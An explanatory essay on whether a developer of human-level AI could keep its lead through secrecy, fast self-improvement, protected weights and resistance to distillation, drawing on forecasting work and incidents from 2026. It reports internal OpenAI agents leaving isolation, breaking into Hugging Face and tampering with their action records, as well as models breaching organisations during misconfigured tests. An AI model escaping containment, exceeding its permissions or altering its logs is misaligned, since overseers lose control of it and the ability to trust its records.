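# Could a developer with human-level AI keep its lead by secrecy and a fast takeoff?

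## The argument and its terms

According to a recurring argument, whoever first builds human-level AI could turn a head start of a few months into a lead that nobody else can close. The developer would keep the system secret, set many fast copies of it to work on AI research, and use each improved version to build the next. Rivals would continue at human speed because they did not know about the system or could not reproduce it. The argument's premises are older than today's AI companies, and people have disputed nearly every premise.

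Human-level AI means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work of a skilled person. The phrase is a little misleading, since a machine that matched a person in quality of thought would still have a computer's speed and memory. One participant made this point in the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), part of an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, arguing that an AI that reached human level purely by thinking better would be superintelligent at once. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less.

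Laid out one by one, the steps are:

1. A developer builds human-level AI before anyone else.
2. Outsiders do not learn that the system exists, or they learn of it and cannot copy it.
3. The developer runs the system fast and in many copies, and puts the copies to work on AI research.
4. Each improved system is better at AI research, and so improves the next one.
5. The developer's lead grows well beyond the original head start.

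Steps 2 and 3 depend on how developers make and run AI systems. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called the model weights, over a very large number of examples until the model does its task well. Inference is running a trained model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Compute is the processing power that training and inference use, and every developer has a limited amount of it. Because the weights are data, a developer can run as many copies of a model as its compute allows without training it again. Someone who steals the weights can also run the model without training it.

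### Where the argument comes from

Step 4 has the longest history. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would use.

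Good began with a machine far more capable than any human, but the secrecy argument begins with one only as capable as a skilled person, so it needs step 3 to supply the extra research power. Shulman (2011), writing about AI arms races, observed that more computing power would allow either AIs that run at superhuman speed or very numerous copies. He thought progress would speed up greatly and people would lose the ability to supervise the AIs in any detail. More recently, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, says that shortly after AI can automate AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Forethought's threshold covers only AI research, which is a narrower requirement than human-level AI, so a developer might meet it sooner.

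Good's argument also leaves out who owns the machine. So does the claim, surveyed in Muehlhauser (2012), that human-level AI would have a good chance of leading to vastly superhuman AI through an intelligence explosion. That claim could be true whether one company led or twenty were level.

Bostrom's book, published in 2014, took up both the speed of takeoff and the question of a lone front-runner. He sorted takeoffs into slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days), so a takeoff of three months, fast by the looser definition above, was moderate by his. He summed up the speed in a formula:

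$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve with that effort. The rate of improvement is the first divided by the second. Once the AI supplies part of the effort, optimization power grows as the AI gets smarter. Nobody has units for either quantity, and one reader in the group asked why the relation should be a quotient, but it is still useful for seeing what step 4 requires.

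Bostrom's "crossover" is the point beyond which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work. Grace illustrated the idea with Google. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its work time, and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback would take a very long time to have much effect. If Google's products touched nearly everything its employees did, a 10% improvement would make them close to 10% more productive, and the feedback might become noticeable. An AI that does most of the research on its own successor is the extreme case. Whether progress then accelerates or dies out depends on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, Yudkowsky's term in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* for roughly how much further improvement each improvement produces.

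Bostrom asked whether one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. According to Katja Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), he thought a faster takeoff made this likelier because it widens the gap between projects. Step 5 is a more modest claim, since a developer could have a huge lead in AI without being close to world domination. Grace also pointed out that all the copies of an AI taken together might far outdo the rest of humanity without giving anyone such an advantage, if they were spread among many owners, as new technologies usually are.

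### The exchange of December 2013

A short forum exchange from before Bostrom's book covers most of the later dispute. Brian Tomasik had already written *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), an essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He thought governments would probably end up controlling AI development, but that a private project might escape their control if the takeoff came before anyone realised what was happening, or if the developers stayed underground long enough or moved to a country that would shelter them.

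Under the forum version, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, a commenter objected to the idea that the first AI would take over the world. Neither the first operating system nor the first search engine had done so, and historically, the commenter wrote, "pioneers typically get their lunch eaten by bigger fish". Another participant cited the first hominid species with human-level intelligence as a rival precedent, then argued from the technology instead. If AI research went secret, this participant thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that a second team would reach superhuman AI before the team that had first reached human level. If research stayed fully public, many teams might remain in close competition. Even then, the participant argued, human-level AI could run very quickly, so it could probably improve itself fast enough to stay ahead.

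The sceptical commenter argued that machine intelligence would not stay secret for long, because of the economic pressure to embed it in other things. The commenter agreed that everything would go faster, but thought it would do so about equally for all players, and called this "internet time".

The precedents don't settle much. An operating system does not write its own successor, which is the point at issue, and early hominids were not competing research teams. The argument from the technology is better, but its conclusion is weaker than step 5. It supports only the view that the first team will probably stay first, and that lead could be only three weeks.

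The economic pressure to sell a new technology is a serious consideration. In a guest passage in Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a small group with a new technology usually sells or leases it to society at large, because a technology's usefulness is proportional to the scale at which people can deploy it. War is the main exception, because a sale may strengthen the enemy. Grace suspected that developers would not agonise over whether to sell or hoard, since one would be obviously better in the circumstances. She gave the example of a lone inventor of writing, who could reasonably have seen it as a candidate for radically faster self-improvement but probably still should not have hoarded it to try to seize power alone.

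### Secrecy about existence and secrecy about method

The sceptic's remark about embedding conflates hiding that a system exists with hiding how to build it. Hiding how to build it means protecting both the research ideas and the weights. A company that sells access to a model over the internet reveals that the model exists but can still keep much of its method secret. So commercial pressure is mainly a reason not to hide the system's existence, and step 2 needs only one of the two kinds of secrecy.

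Secrecy about a programme's method and secrecy about its existence also fail in different ways. James Miller, in passages from his book *Singularity Rising* that he pasted into the same thread, imagined an American president addressing his generals. In one scenario the president knows about a Chinese AI programme but has little hope of penetrating it to learn its method, because it consists of twenty software engineers. In another, spies have located a larger Chinese programme that is on course to finish a few months ahead, and the president orders the bombing of its facilities. Knowing that a rival is ahead is enough to start the war, even though nobody has copied anything. These are fictions and prove nothing about how governments would behave, but they show why a developer with perfectly secure weights might still want to hide what it has. The forum post *AI arms race* presents a formal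 model with a similar separation, in which how much the teams know about each other's capabilities is a separate factor from the number of teams and the enmity between them.

Bostrom had worried that competing teams would not share insights about controlling AI. Tomasik added that they would not share insights about making it more capable either, so secrecy about methods might also slow the race. A leader can publish nothing and still read everyone else's papers, but only while the others keep publishing.

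### Lead time and capability gap

There are also two ways to measure a lead. Lead time is the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The capability gap is the difference in their abilities at a given moment. Much of the disagreement over "internet time" comes from confusing the two.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the leader is six months ahead on the day it gets human-level AI, with progress measured in months of work at the ordinary human pace. Suppose also that the AI makes research ten times as fast. If every developer gets the speed-up on that same day, the capability gap is still six months of human-pace work, but the lead time drops to 0.6 months because the follower can now do that work ten times as quickly. In this case the sceptic is right, and general acceleration even shortens the lead in time.

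Now suppose that each developer gets the speed-up only when it has built its own system. The follower spends six months getting there at the old pace, while the leader does sixty months' worth of work. The follower then speeds up too, and needs another six months to reach the point the leader had reached by then. The lead is still six months, but the capability gap has grown from six units to sixty. This is, in outline, Bostrom's reason for expecting a project that starts slightly behind to end up far behind. Which of the two cases applies depends on how the speed-up reaches rivals, which is the issue in step 2.

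### If a step fails

The steps form a chain, but one can fail without the others failing. If step 1 fails because three developers reach human-level AI in the same fortnight, steps 3 and 4 may still hold for each of them, and there may still be a fast takeoff, but without a runaway leader.

Step 2 can fail partially. If only the system's existence leaks, the later steps can still succeed, but rivals will speed up their work and a government may intervene. If the weights leak, the thief can also carry out steps 3 and 4. The developer keeps any advantage it has in compute and in knowing how to build the next system, but step 5 becomes doubtful.

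If step 3 fails, the result is modest. Suppose the first human-level system needs so much compute that the developer can run only thirty copies at human speed. The developer has in effect hired thirty people. The loop in step 4 still runs, but slowly, unless the AI researchers are better than human ones, which was Good's starting point. Even many copies may not be enough. Grace reported an objection from the writer Kevin Kelly, who thinks faster thought cannot speed up progress much because slower processes will soon hold it back. A commenter in her reading group also doubted that reaching human level would bring sudden gains, because developers would already have used the easy ones, such as adding hardware or letting the system read the internet, to get that far.

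Losing step 4 weakens the argument less than one might expect. The tenfold example above involves no feedback. The speed-up happens once and then stays constant, yet the capability gap still grows tenfold before the follower gets the same speed-up. Without step 4, the argument loses the prospect of an advantage that keeps compounding. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes expects an extremely sharp and local takeoff even without recursive self-improvement, that is, without AI improving its own successors. His premise is that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has yet discovered, and that developing it would take very little research once somebody did. His case for the takeoff depends on that premise. He also expects the AI itself to gain the decisive strategic advantage, so his scenario would not help a developer keep its lead.

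Finally, the developer could end up without a lead even if steps 1 to 4 all hold. It might rent the system to its competitors because the income is too large to refuse, or the state might intervene. Tomasik expected the US military to confiscate the leading project at some point, unless the military was already ahead in secret, after which the lead might keep growing under a different owner.

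## Hiding the existence of a human-level system

A developer hiding a human-level AI would need to conceal that its newest internal model can do the work of a skilled person, which the models it sells cannot. It would not need a secret building, because the model would be a set of weights running in data centres that outsiders can already see from the air. Everybody would also know already that the company was trying to build such a system.

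### Who would know, and what outsiders see

The people who trained and tested the system would know about it, and so would the company's leaders and security staff. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a forecasting group, predicted that only leadership, security and a few teams in an internal silo would know what the latest systems could do. By AGI he meant a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task, which is a higher bar than a skilled person's level.

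He also expected the developer to tell the White House, because a president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already knew about it would be inclined to see the whistleblower as a traitor.

Outsiders would depend largely on what the company chose to publish. Developers commonly use a model inside the company before they release it, a practice called internal deployment. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that some systems may never be released, and that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appear to have been used internally before release. Companies usually publish information about a model's abilities around the time they release it. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), it is unclear whether they test internal models in the same way. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in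 AI Regulation*, add that public scrutiny gives companies some reason to fix a released model's problems, and that this pressure disappears when outsiders can't see the model.

Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, concluded in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that companies could automate a substantial part of AI research without outsiders seeing it. One reason they gave is that reporting rules either cover such uses poorly or don't specify what to report.

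*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) singles out one internal figure that would be revealing to outsiders, the share of a developer's inference compute that goes to internal models. A company that moved much of its compute and staff from serving customers to internal work would probably be automating its research. The paper also calls for developers to disclose how far internal models differ from public ones in fields such as hacking. A developer might prefer to keep this information private because it could reveal a new training run to a competitor well before release, and a large shift towards internal use could push competitors to speed up.

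### Reasons to keep quiet

The most developed case that a company might hide a human-level system is a 2025 forum essay on secret intelligence explosions. The author used the term for a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they surpass human ability in every domain of interest, perhaps within a few months. The author thought a secret intelligence explosion somewhat unlikely, but plausible enough to worry about.

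On this account a company with automated researchers would care less about selling its best model, because the model would be worth more doing research. Publicity would also bring trouble from several directions:

- Competitors might race harder if they believed the winner would take everything.
- Hostile states would have a stronger reason to steal the system.
- The company's own government might slow the work down, shut it down or nationalise the company, especially if the public panicked about jobs or catastrophe.
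- If the government instead took the project up as a matter of national security, secrecy would come with it, since large military projects are secret by default.

AI researchers find at least part of this believable. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Twenty gave a clear answer when asked what companies would do with models that could meaningfully accelerate AI research. Half of them expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on factors such as the company.

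These numbers come from 25 volunteers out of 182 people invited, and the interviewers recruited some of them because they had published on self-improving AI. The reasons they gave are more useful than the totals. Twelve mentioned competitive advantage, and ten mentioned limited compute, since chips that are serving customers can't run AI researchers at the same time. One participant guessed that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries. Six mentioned security, including the risk that rivals would train their own models on a public model's outputs.

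But most of these are reasons to withhold a model, which a company can do while still announcing that it exists. This is true of scarce compute and of the fear that others will copy the model through its outputs. A company has reason to hide the model's existence if the news would lead competitors to speed up, thieves to try to steal it or governments to intervene. Whether these risks outweigh the benefits of announcing a breakthrough depends on how much rivals would change their behaviour in response. Kokotajlo once thought the effect would be large. By 2025 he believed that rivals would be racing about as hard as they could anyway, which removes one good reason for secrecy, though he still expected the leaders of such a project to fear that an announcement would speed rivals up.

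### A workforce that does not go home

Large secret projects have usually been hard to hide because many people know about them. The essay's main new idea is that automation reduces this problem just when secrecy becomes valuable. If AI systems do the engineering, a very small group of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers, so fewer people at the company would need to know.

The author compared an AI workforce with human researchers on a secret military project in a dictatorship. The dictatorship might confine its researchers to the site, monitor their conversations, interrogate them repeatedly and mislead them about what their colleagues were doing. These measures are expensive and make people work badly. Similar measures would cost little with AI workers. An AI system has no legal rights and no family to confide in, and the company can record everything it writes and easily erase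 its memory. The company could also divide knowledge among the remaining human employees so that few of them understood the whole project. AI assistants might reduce the usual drawbacks of such silos by giving people particular facts when their work required them.

One reviewer of the essay doubted that companies would reorganise themselves like this, because they have inertia and generally respect their employees' preferences. The author thought these points were reasonable but would matter little if senior leaders really wanted such a team. Kokotajlo made the same basic prediction without the detail. He thought automated research would need fewer people than recent secret projects at technology companies, and that leaders would try to keep AGI secret for longer than earlier models, even while using it to build stronger systems.

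The weak point is the assumption that AI workers stay where the company puts them. The 2025 essay described AI systems as unable to leave their workplace. But Chan and colleagues recount that in July 2026, roughly 1,200 internal OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation from one another set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. A company can erase an AI worker's memory, but that does little to preserve secrecy if the worker has already attacked somebody else's computers.

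### How long developers have actually waited

Kokotajlo guessed in 2025, without listing cases, that developers typically announced a new frontier capability about three to nine months after it first existed. Rough dates for older models fit this fairly well. OpenAI seems to have finished the main training of GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. It said it had spent six months on safety work and further refinement before the release. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one participant in an online discussion estimated a delay of two to nine months, based on a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the training had taken place nine to twelve months earlier. The range is wide because Amodei could have meant either of two versions of the model. The same participant thought that periods of purely internal use had, up to then, been stable or getting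 shorter.

The cases from 2026 are better documented. In these cases, outsiders learned that a model existed and gained access to it at different times, whereas both used to happen on the same day.

Anthropic first used Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment*. The public learned of it by accident thirty days later. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March that the company had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store, along with close to 3,000 other unpublished items. Anthropic's publishing software made files public by default, and the company blamed human error. A small group of early-access customers was already testing the model. Anthropic confirmed that the model existed and called it the most capable it had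 built. The general public still could not use it four months after internal use began.

Anthropic voluntarily disclosed another internal model, "Model 2", in a risk report of 14 August 2026. The model appeared to be stronger than Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's staff were using it heavily for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. He also noted that Anthropic's report covered events only up to 15 July, so its information was a month old when it was published.

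Outsiders have learned of OpenAI's unreleased models both from the press and from OpenAI itself. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026, but shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The Wall Street Journal revealed this on 28 September, and Reuters (2026) relayed its report in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by another unreleased model, as The Next Web (2026) described in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. The company had already made a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, based on the same model's work in September.

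By November, employees were talking about the unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described a widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* relayed the story's account of an Anthropic mathematician who had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, the unreleased models were reportedly far more capable than the public ones.

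In 2026, companies held some models back for a long time or indefinitely, but they did not keep the models' existence secret for very long. Mythos is the only one of these cases with a firm starting date. Its existence stayed secret for a month of internal use, which is shorter than Kokotajlo's range. The comparison is imperfect because he counts from when a capability first exists, which was presumably some time before 24 February, and because Anthropic did not choose when the secret came out. There is also a selection effect, because these cases cannot include models that developers have successfully hidden.

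One exercise partly avoids this problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for access to their most capable internal models between 16 February and 16 March 2026, and all four provided it. A third-party digest, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), adds that METR found none of these models significantly more capable than the best publicly documented ones as of 19 May. If that is accurate, it is decent evidence against a large hidden lead at those four companies in early 2026. It does not exclude one, because the companies themselves confirmed which models were their best, each could have withdrawn at any point without METR mentioning it, and the May comparison date gave them at least two months to publicly document what METR had seen.

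### What could give the project away

Data centres are the most visible part of any AI project. The largest are much bigger than a football field and show up in satellite photographs, and their power use is hard to hide. The essay's author replied that a company would do most of its building before the intelligence explosion began, and that a data centre serving a weak model to the public looks the same as one running a strong model for internal research. Someone might still notice that a company had far more inference compute than its public products needed. To work that out, an outsider would have to know how much compute each product uses, and companies can serve small, efficient models that use little. The reply is convincing for a company that already has an enormous public business, but not for an unknown newcomer, whose first large data centre would attract attention.

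A commenter on the essay pointed out that if only one or two firms could build a human-level system, governments would know which ones to watch. Seven of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected governments to intervene in some way against companies that kept such systems to themselves, and one predicted that the FBI would raid them.

Money is a harder problem for a hidden project. Ten of the same researchers thought financial pressure would favour public release. A startup founder among them said companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue. Four mentioned that outside customers find valuable uses in fields where the developer has no expertise.

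In reply, the essay extrapolated from training costs to a rough estimate of $70 million to $2 trillion for an intelligence explosion, with $10 billion to $100 billion as the main case. Private investors have financed projects on that scale before: the Channel Tunnel cost about $21 billion in today's money and the Gorgon natural gas project $54 billion. A company could also keep selling weaker models, or give limited access to a few customers in fields such as quantitative finance, where a little extra intelligence is worth a lot. A government could pay for the whole project, but more officials would then know about it.

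The budget is very loose, since its high end is almost 30,000 times its low end. The best precedent cited, the $40 billion that OpenAI raised in 2025, also counts against secrecy, because investors gave that money to the maker of a hugely popular public product. Selling weaker models is the better answer, because it lets the company earn revenue without revealing its best model. One of Field and colleagues' interviewees expected companies to keep a large model private and sell cheaper ones derived from it.

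A developer also couldn't keep a system secret if the system had to learn continually from millions of users. Kokotajlo accepted this, but he didn't expect the first AGI to be developed that way.

An employee could also reveal the system, but the essay's author worried more about whether anyone would listen than about whether somebody would speak up. A researcher who announced that the company's AI was massively speeding up research would sound like the many people who have overhyped AI before. Claims of harm might be taken more seriously. The author and the commenters thought a whistleblower would probably need evidence to be convincing, such as the system's research output or a good deal of internal correspondence. One commenter added that frequent false rumours would make a true one harder to believe. If the episode lasted only a few months, the public might not work out in time whether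 the whistleblower was right.

Events in 2026 suggest that disclosures are more effective when many people come forward. More than two dozen people spoke to Axios, and other outlets took up the story. Both companies responded, and neither response, as Yeni Şafak relayed it, disputed that the models existed. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. This only partly tests the essay's worry, because OpenAI had already shown publicly what its mathematics model could do, so the sources were describing the risks of a model already known to exist. A lone employee at a company that had published nothing would have a much harder time.

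An AI system can also expose itself by acting outside the company. Hugging Face was attacked on 11–13 July 2026 and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026). A plan for secrecy is little help when the outside world learns of a break-in four days before the developer knows it was involved.

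Other incidents have stayed hidden for longer. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models, one of them internal, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. An intrusion reveals that a capable system exists only when somebody notices it and traces it to its source, and even then it doesn't reveal how good the system is at research.

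### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is the usual precedent for hiding a technical project of this size. At its peak it employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were helping to make. It built whole towns and spent about two billion dollars, and the great majority of Congress did not know what the money was for. Kokotajlo notes that its leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared Congress would cut off the funds.

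In 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had to tell a few congressional leaders about the Manhattan Project so that they could get its funding through Congress. Harry Truman was not among them. As a senator he had led a committee investigating war spending, and he dropped an inquiry into the project's plants when Stimson asked him to. He learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

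The Soviet Union knew far more. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed its intelligence services detailed information about the bomb, and he was not their only source. The secrecy itself had already been a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb programme. When Truman told Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945 that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force, Stalin's spies had been following the project for years.

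So a very large workforce does not rule out secrecy if most workers see only a small part of the job. The project was much less successful at keeping its secret from a foreign state determined to find out. Kokotajlo draws this lesson for AI and expects the Chinese government to find out about a secret American project, whatever the American public knows. The 2025 essay does not discuss the bomb, but it lists discovery by foreign intelligence agencies, particularly China's, among the objections to its own thesis, since governments might then feel less pressure to run a covert project. It treats the objection as reasonable but not decisive.

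In some respects, secrecy would be harder for an AI company than it was for the Manhattan Project. The project had wartime censorship, military police and workers who mostly believed in the war, whereas a company relies on employment contracts and its researchers can leave for a competitor. Three of Field and colleagues' interviewees doubted that companies could hold on to an advantage, citing staff who change jobs, rivals who discover the same thing independently, and spies. But a company would have less to hide, because everybody already knows which companies are attempting human-level AI, while the Manhattan Project had to hide the fact that anyone was attempting a bomb. If a company announces nothing new for six months, outsiders may think it has made no progress.

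Discovery did not immediately end the American nuclear lead either. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test, even with stolen designs. Four years would be a very long time in AI. But a rival that learns of a system still has to build or steal it, so a developer may keep its lead after its system is discovered for as long as it can protect its methods and weights.

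### Why progress can look sudden from outside

Outsiders who see only a company's releases see progress in steps, even if it is smooth inside the company. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions of models that it does not intend to release. Its staff can watch abilities grow from one version to the next, while the public can compare only the models released every few months.

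The jumps in capability between public releases get bigger if research speeds up and the release schedule stays the same. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a developer releases a model every four months and holds each one back for three. At the ordinary pace of research, each release brings four months of progress, and the company's internal models are three months ahead of the public ones. If AI then makes research five times as fast, each release brings twenty months of progress at the old pace, and the same three-month delay hides fifteen, even though the company is no more secretive than before. The essay's author made this point in reply to a commenter who thought a secret intelligence explosion implied a discontinuous jump. The author expected the usefulness of AI systems to grow fairly continuously inside the companies but discontinuously outside them.

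Longer delays between releases make capability jumps larger for outsiders. AI Futures Project opposed holding back public releases while internal use continues, partly because society would then face a large jump without having had a chance to adapt to the steps in between. Some jumps are probably large even for insiders, though. Anthropic, whose staff had seen the intermediate versions, called Mythos a "step change", and Axios reported that the improvement from Mythos to Model 2 was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

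## Keeping methods and model weights from rivals

A rival trying to catch up with a developer known to have human-level AI needs either a copy of the weights or enough knowledge, data and compute to train an equivalent model. Knowledge gets out through published papers, staff who change jobs, and theft. A rival that can use the model can also learn from its answers.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, described the leader's position with a simple model. Each project makes discoveries, decides whether to publish them, and can use its own private discoveries plus everything public. For example, with invented numbers, if the leader makes 12 discoveries a month and its closest rival makes 10, both keep all of theirs private, and everyone else publishes a total of 50 a month, then after a year the leader has 744 discoveries to work with and the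 rival has 720. Although the rest of the world has made far more discoveries than the leader, they don't help the rival catch up, because the leader can use them too.

In this model the lead shrinks only when private discoveries get out. Kokotajlo thought leaks and spying would become only slightly more frequent even if research became ten or a hundred times faster, since people and institutions would be much the same as now. He wasn't particularly confident about this, and his view looks weaker now. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that two closed models in April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since the institute began testing. If AI speeds up research, it may speed up spying too, although the leader would have the best AI for its own defence.

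### Papers, job changes and rediscovery

A rival can read a published method freely but needs time to use it. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that even a company that instantly understood a competitor's new method would need a new training run. That might take three months, during which the competitor would move further ahead. The company would also have to work out which details matter. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't let them skip most of the research.

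Staff who leave take with them knowledge that papers omit, such as which ideas failed. California, where several of the leading developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher can often start at a rival immediately. But people move in both directions, and the richest companies can usually pay more, so a leader may well gain more from job changes than it loses. Epoch AI estimated that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, after adjusting for the cost of living.

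A rival can also work out a method for itself once it knows that the result is possible. In late 2020 DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins, but released only a rough outline of the design. Within seven months a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80 on a standard measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored about 90. The team probably used around half as much compute as DeepMind.

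Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, spread faster still. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its R1 model a little over four months later. Epoch AI also reported a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the technique within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI presumably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its real head start was longer than these intervals.

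GPT-4's lead lasted longer. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, Meta's Llama 3 405B, a model with downloadable weights, took more than a year to match it. One plausible explanation is that matching GPT-4 required an enormous training run, whereas reasoning models depended more on an idea. Epoch AI guessed that R1 had used about a tenth of o1's training compute. If this explanation is right, a rival that lacks only an idea may catch up in months, and a developer whose advantage is mostly an idea has the most to gain from hiding that the idea works.

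### Stolen secrets and stolen weights

Employees can steal detailed technical plans. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Starting in May 2022, he had taken thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. By late 2023 he was telling investors in China that his start-up could reproduce and improve on Google's computing platform, but the start-up was still looking for funding. A company that stole these plans would still have to obtain the chips and build the data centre.

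Other claims are less certain. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer who it said had taken confidential files about its Grok models and accepted a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, which denied wrongdoing. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models.

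Stolen weights are useful much sooner than stolen plans, because the thief can run the model as soon as it has enough chips. When Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model in February 2023, somebody posted them publicly within about a week, and anyone with suitable hardware could then use them. The thief doesn't get the training method, though. If the stolen model can't do AI research, it stays as it was on the day of the theft while the developer keeps improving the original.

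RAND, an American research institute, published the usual yardstick for protecting weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Its five security levels depend on the strongest attacker that a developer can probably stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers who attack opportunistically.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. Routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies.
5. The top-priority operations of the most capable of those agencies.

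RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach the fifth level, and that doing so would probably require help from national-security agencies. When Anthropic strengthened its security for the release of Claude Opus 4 a year later, it said the new measures were meant to stop most attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. That is roughly RAND's third level. A government that badly wanted a human-level system would be a fourth- or fifth-level attacker, so this kind of secrecy would protect a developer much better against a competing company than against a determined state.

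### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but a rival can also distill a developer's model if it can collect enough outputs. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made much more detailed accusations, alleging that DeepSeek, MiniMax and a third Chinese developer, Moonshot, had broken its terms of service by collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The three developers mainly sought Claude's abilities in reasoning, coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half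 its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic is an interested party, because it supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and argued that distillation had made those restrictions look less effective than they were. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that China's embassy called accusations of this kind against Moonshot "entirely unfounded". The amounts of data are at least large enough to be useful. Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to distil its own R1 into smaller models. On the same assumption about exchange length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would come to 1.5 billion tokens, the least of any accused company, although DeepSeek is the best known of them.

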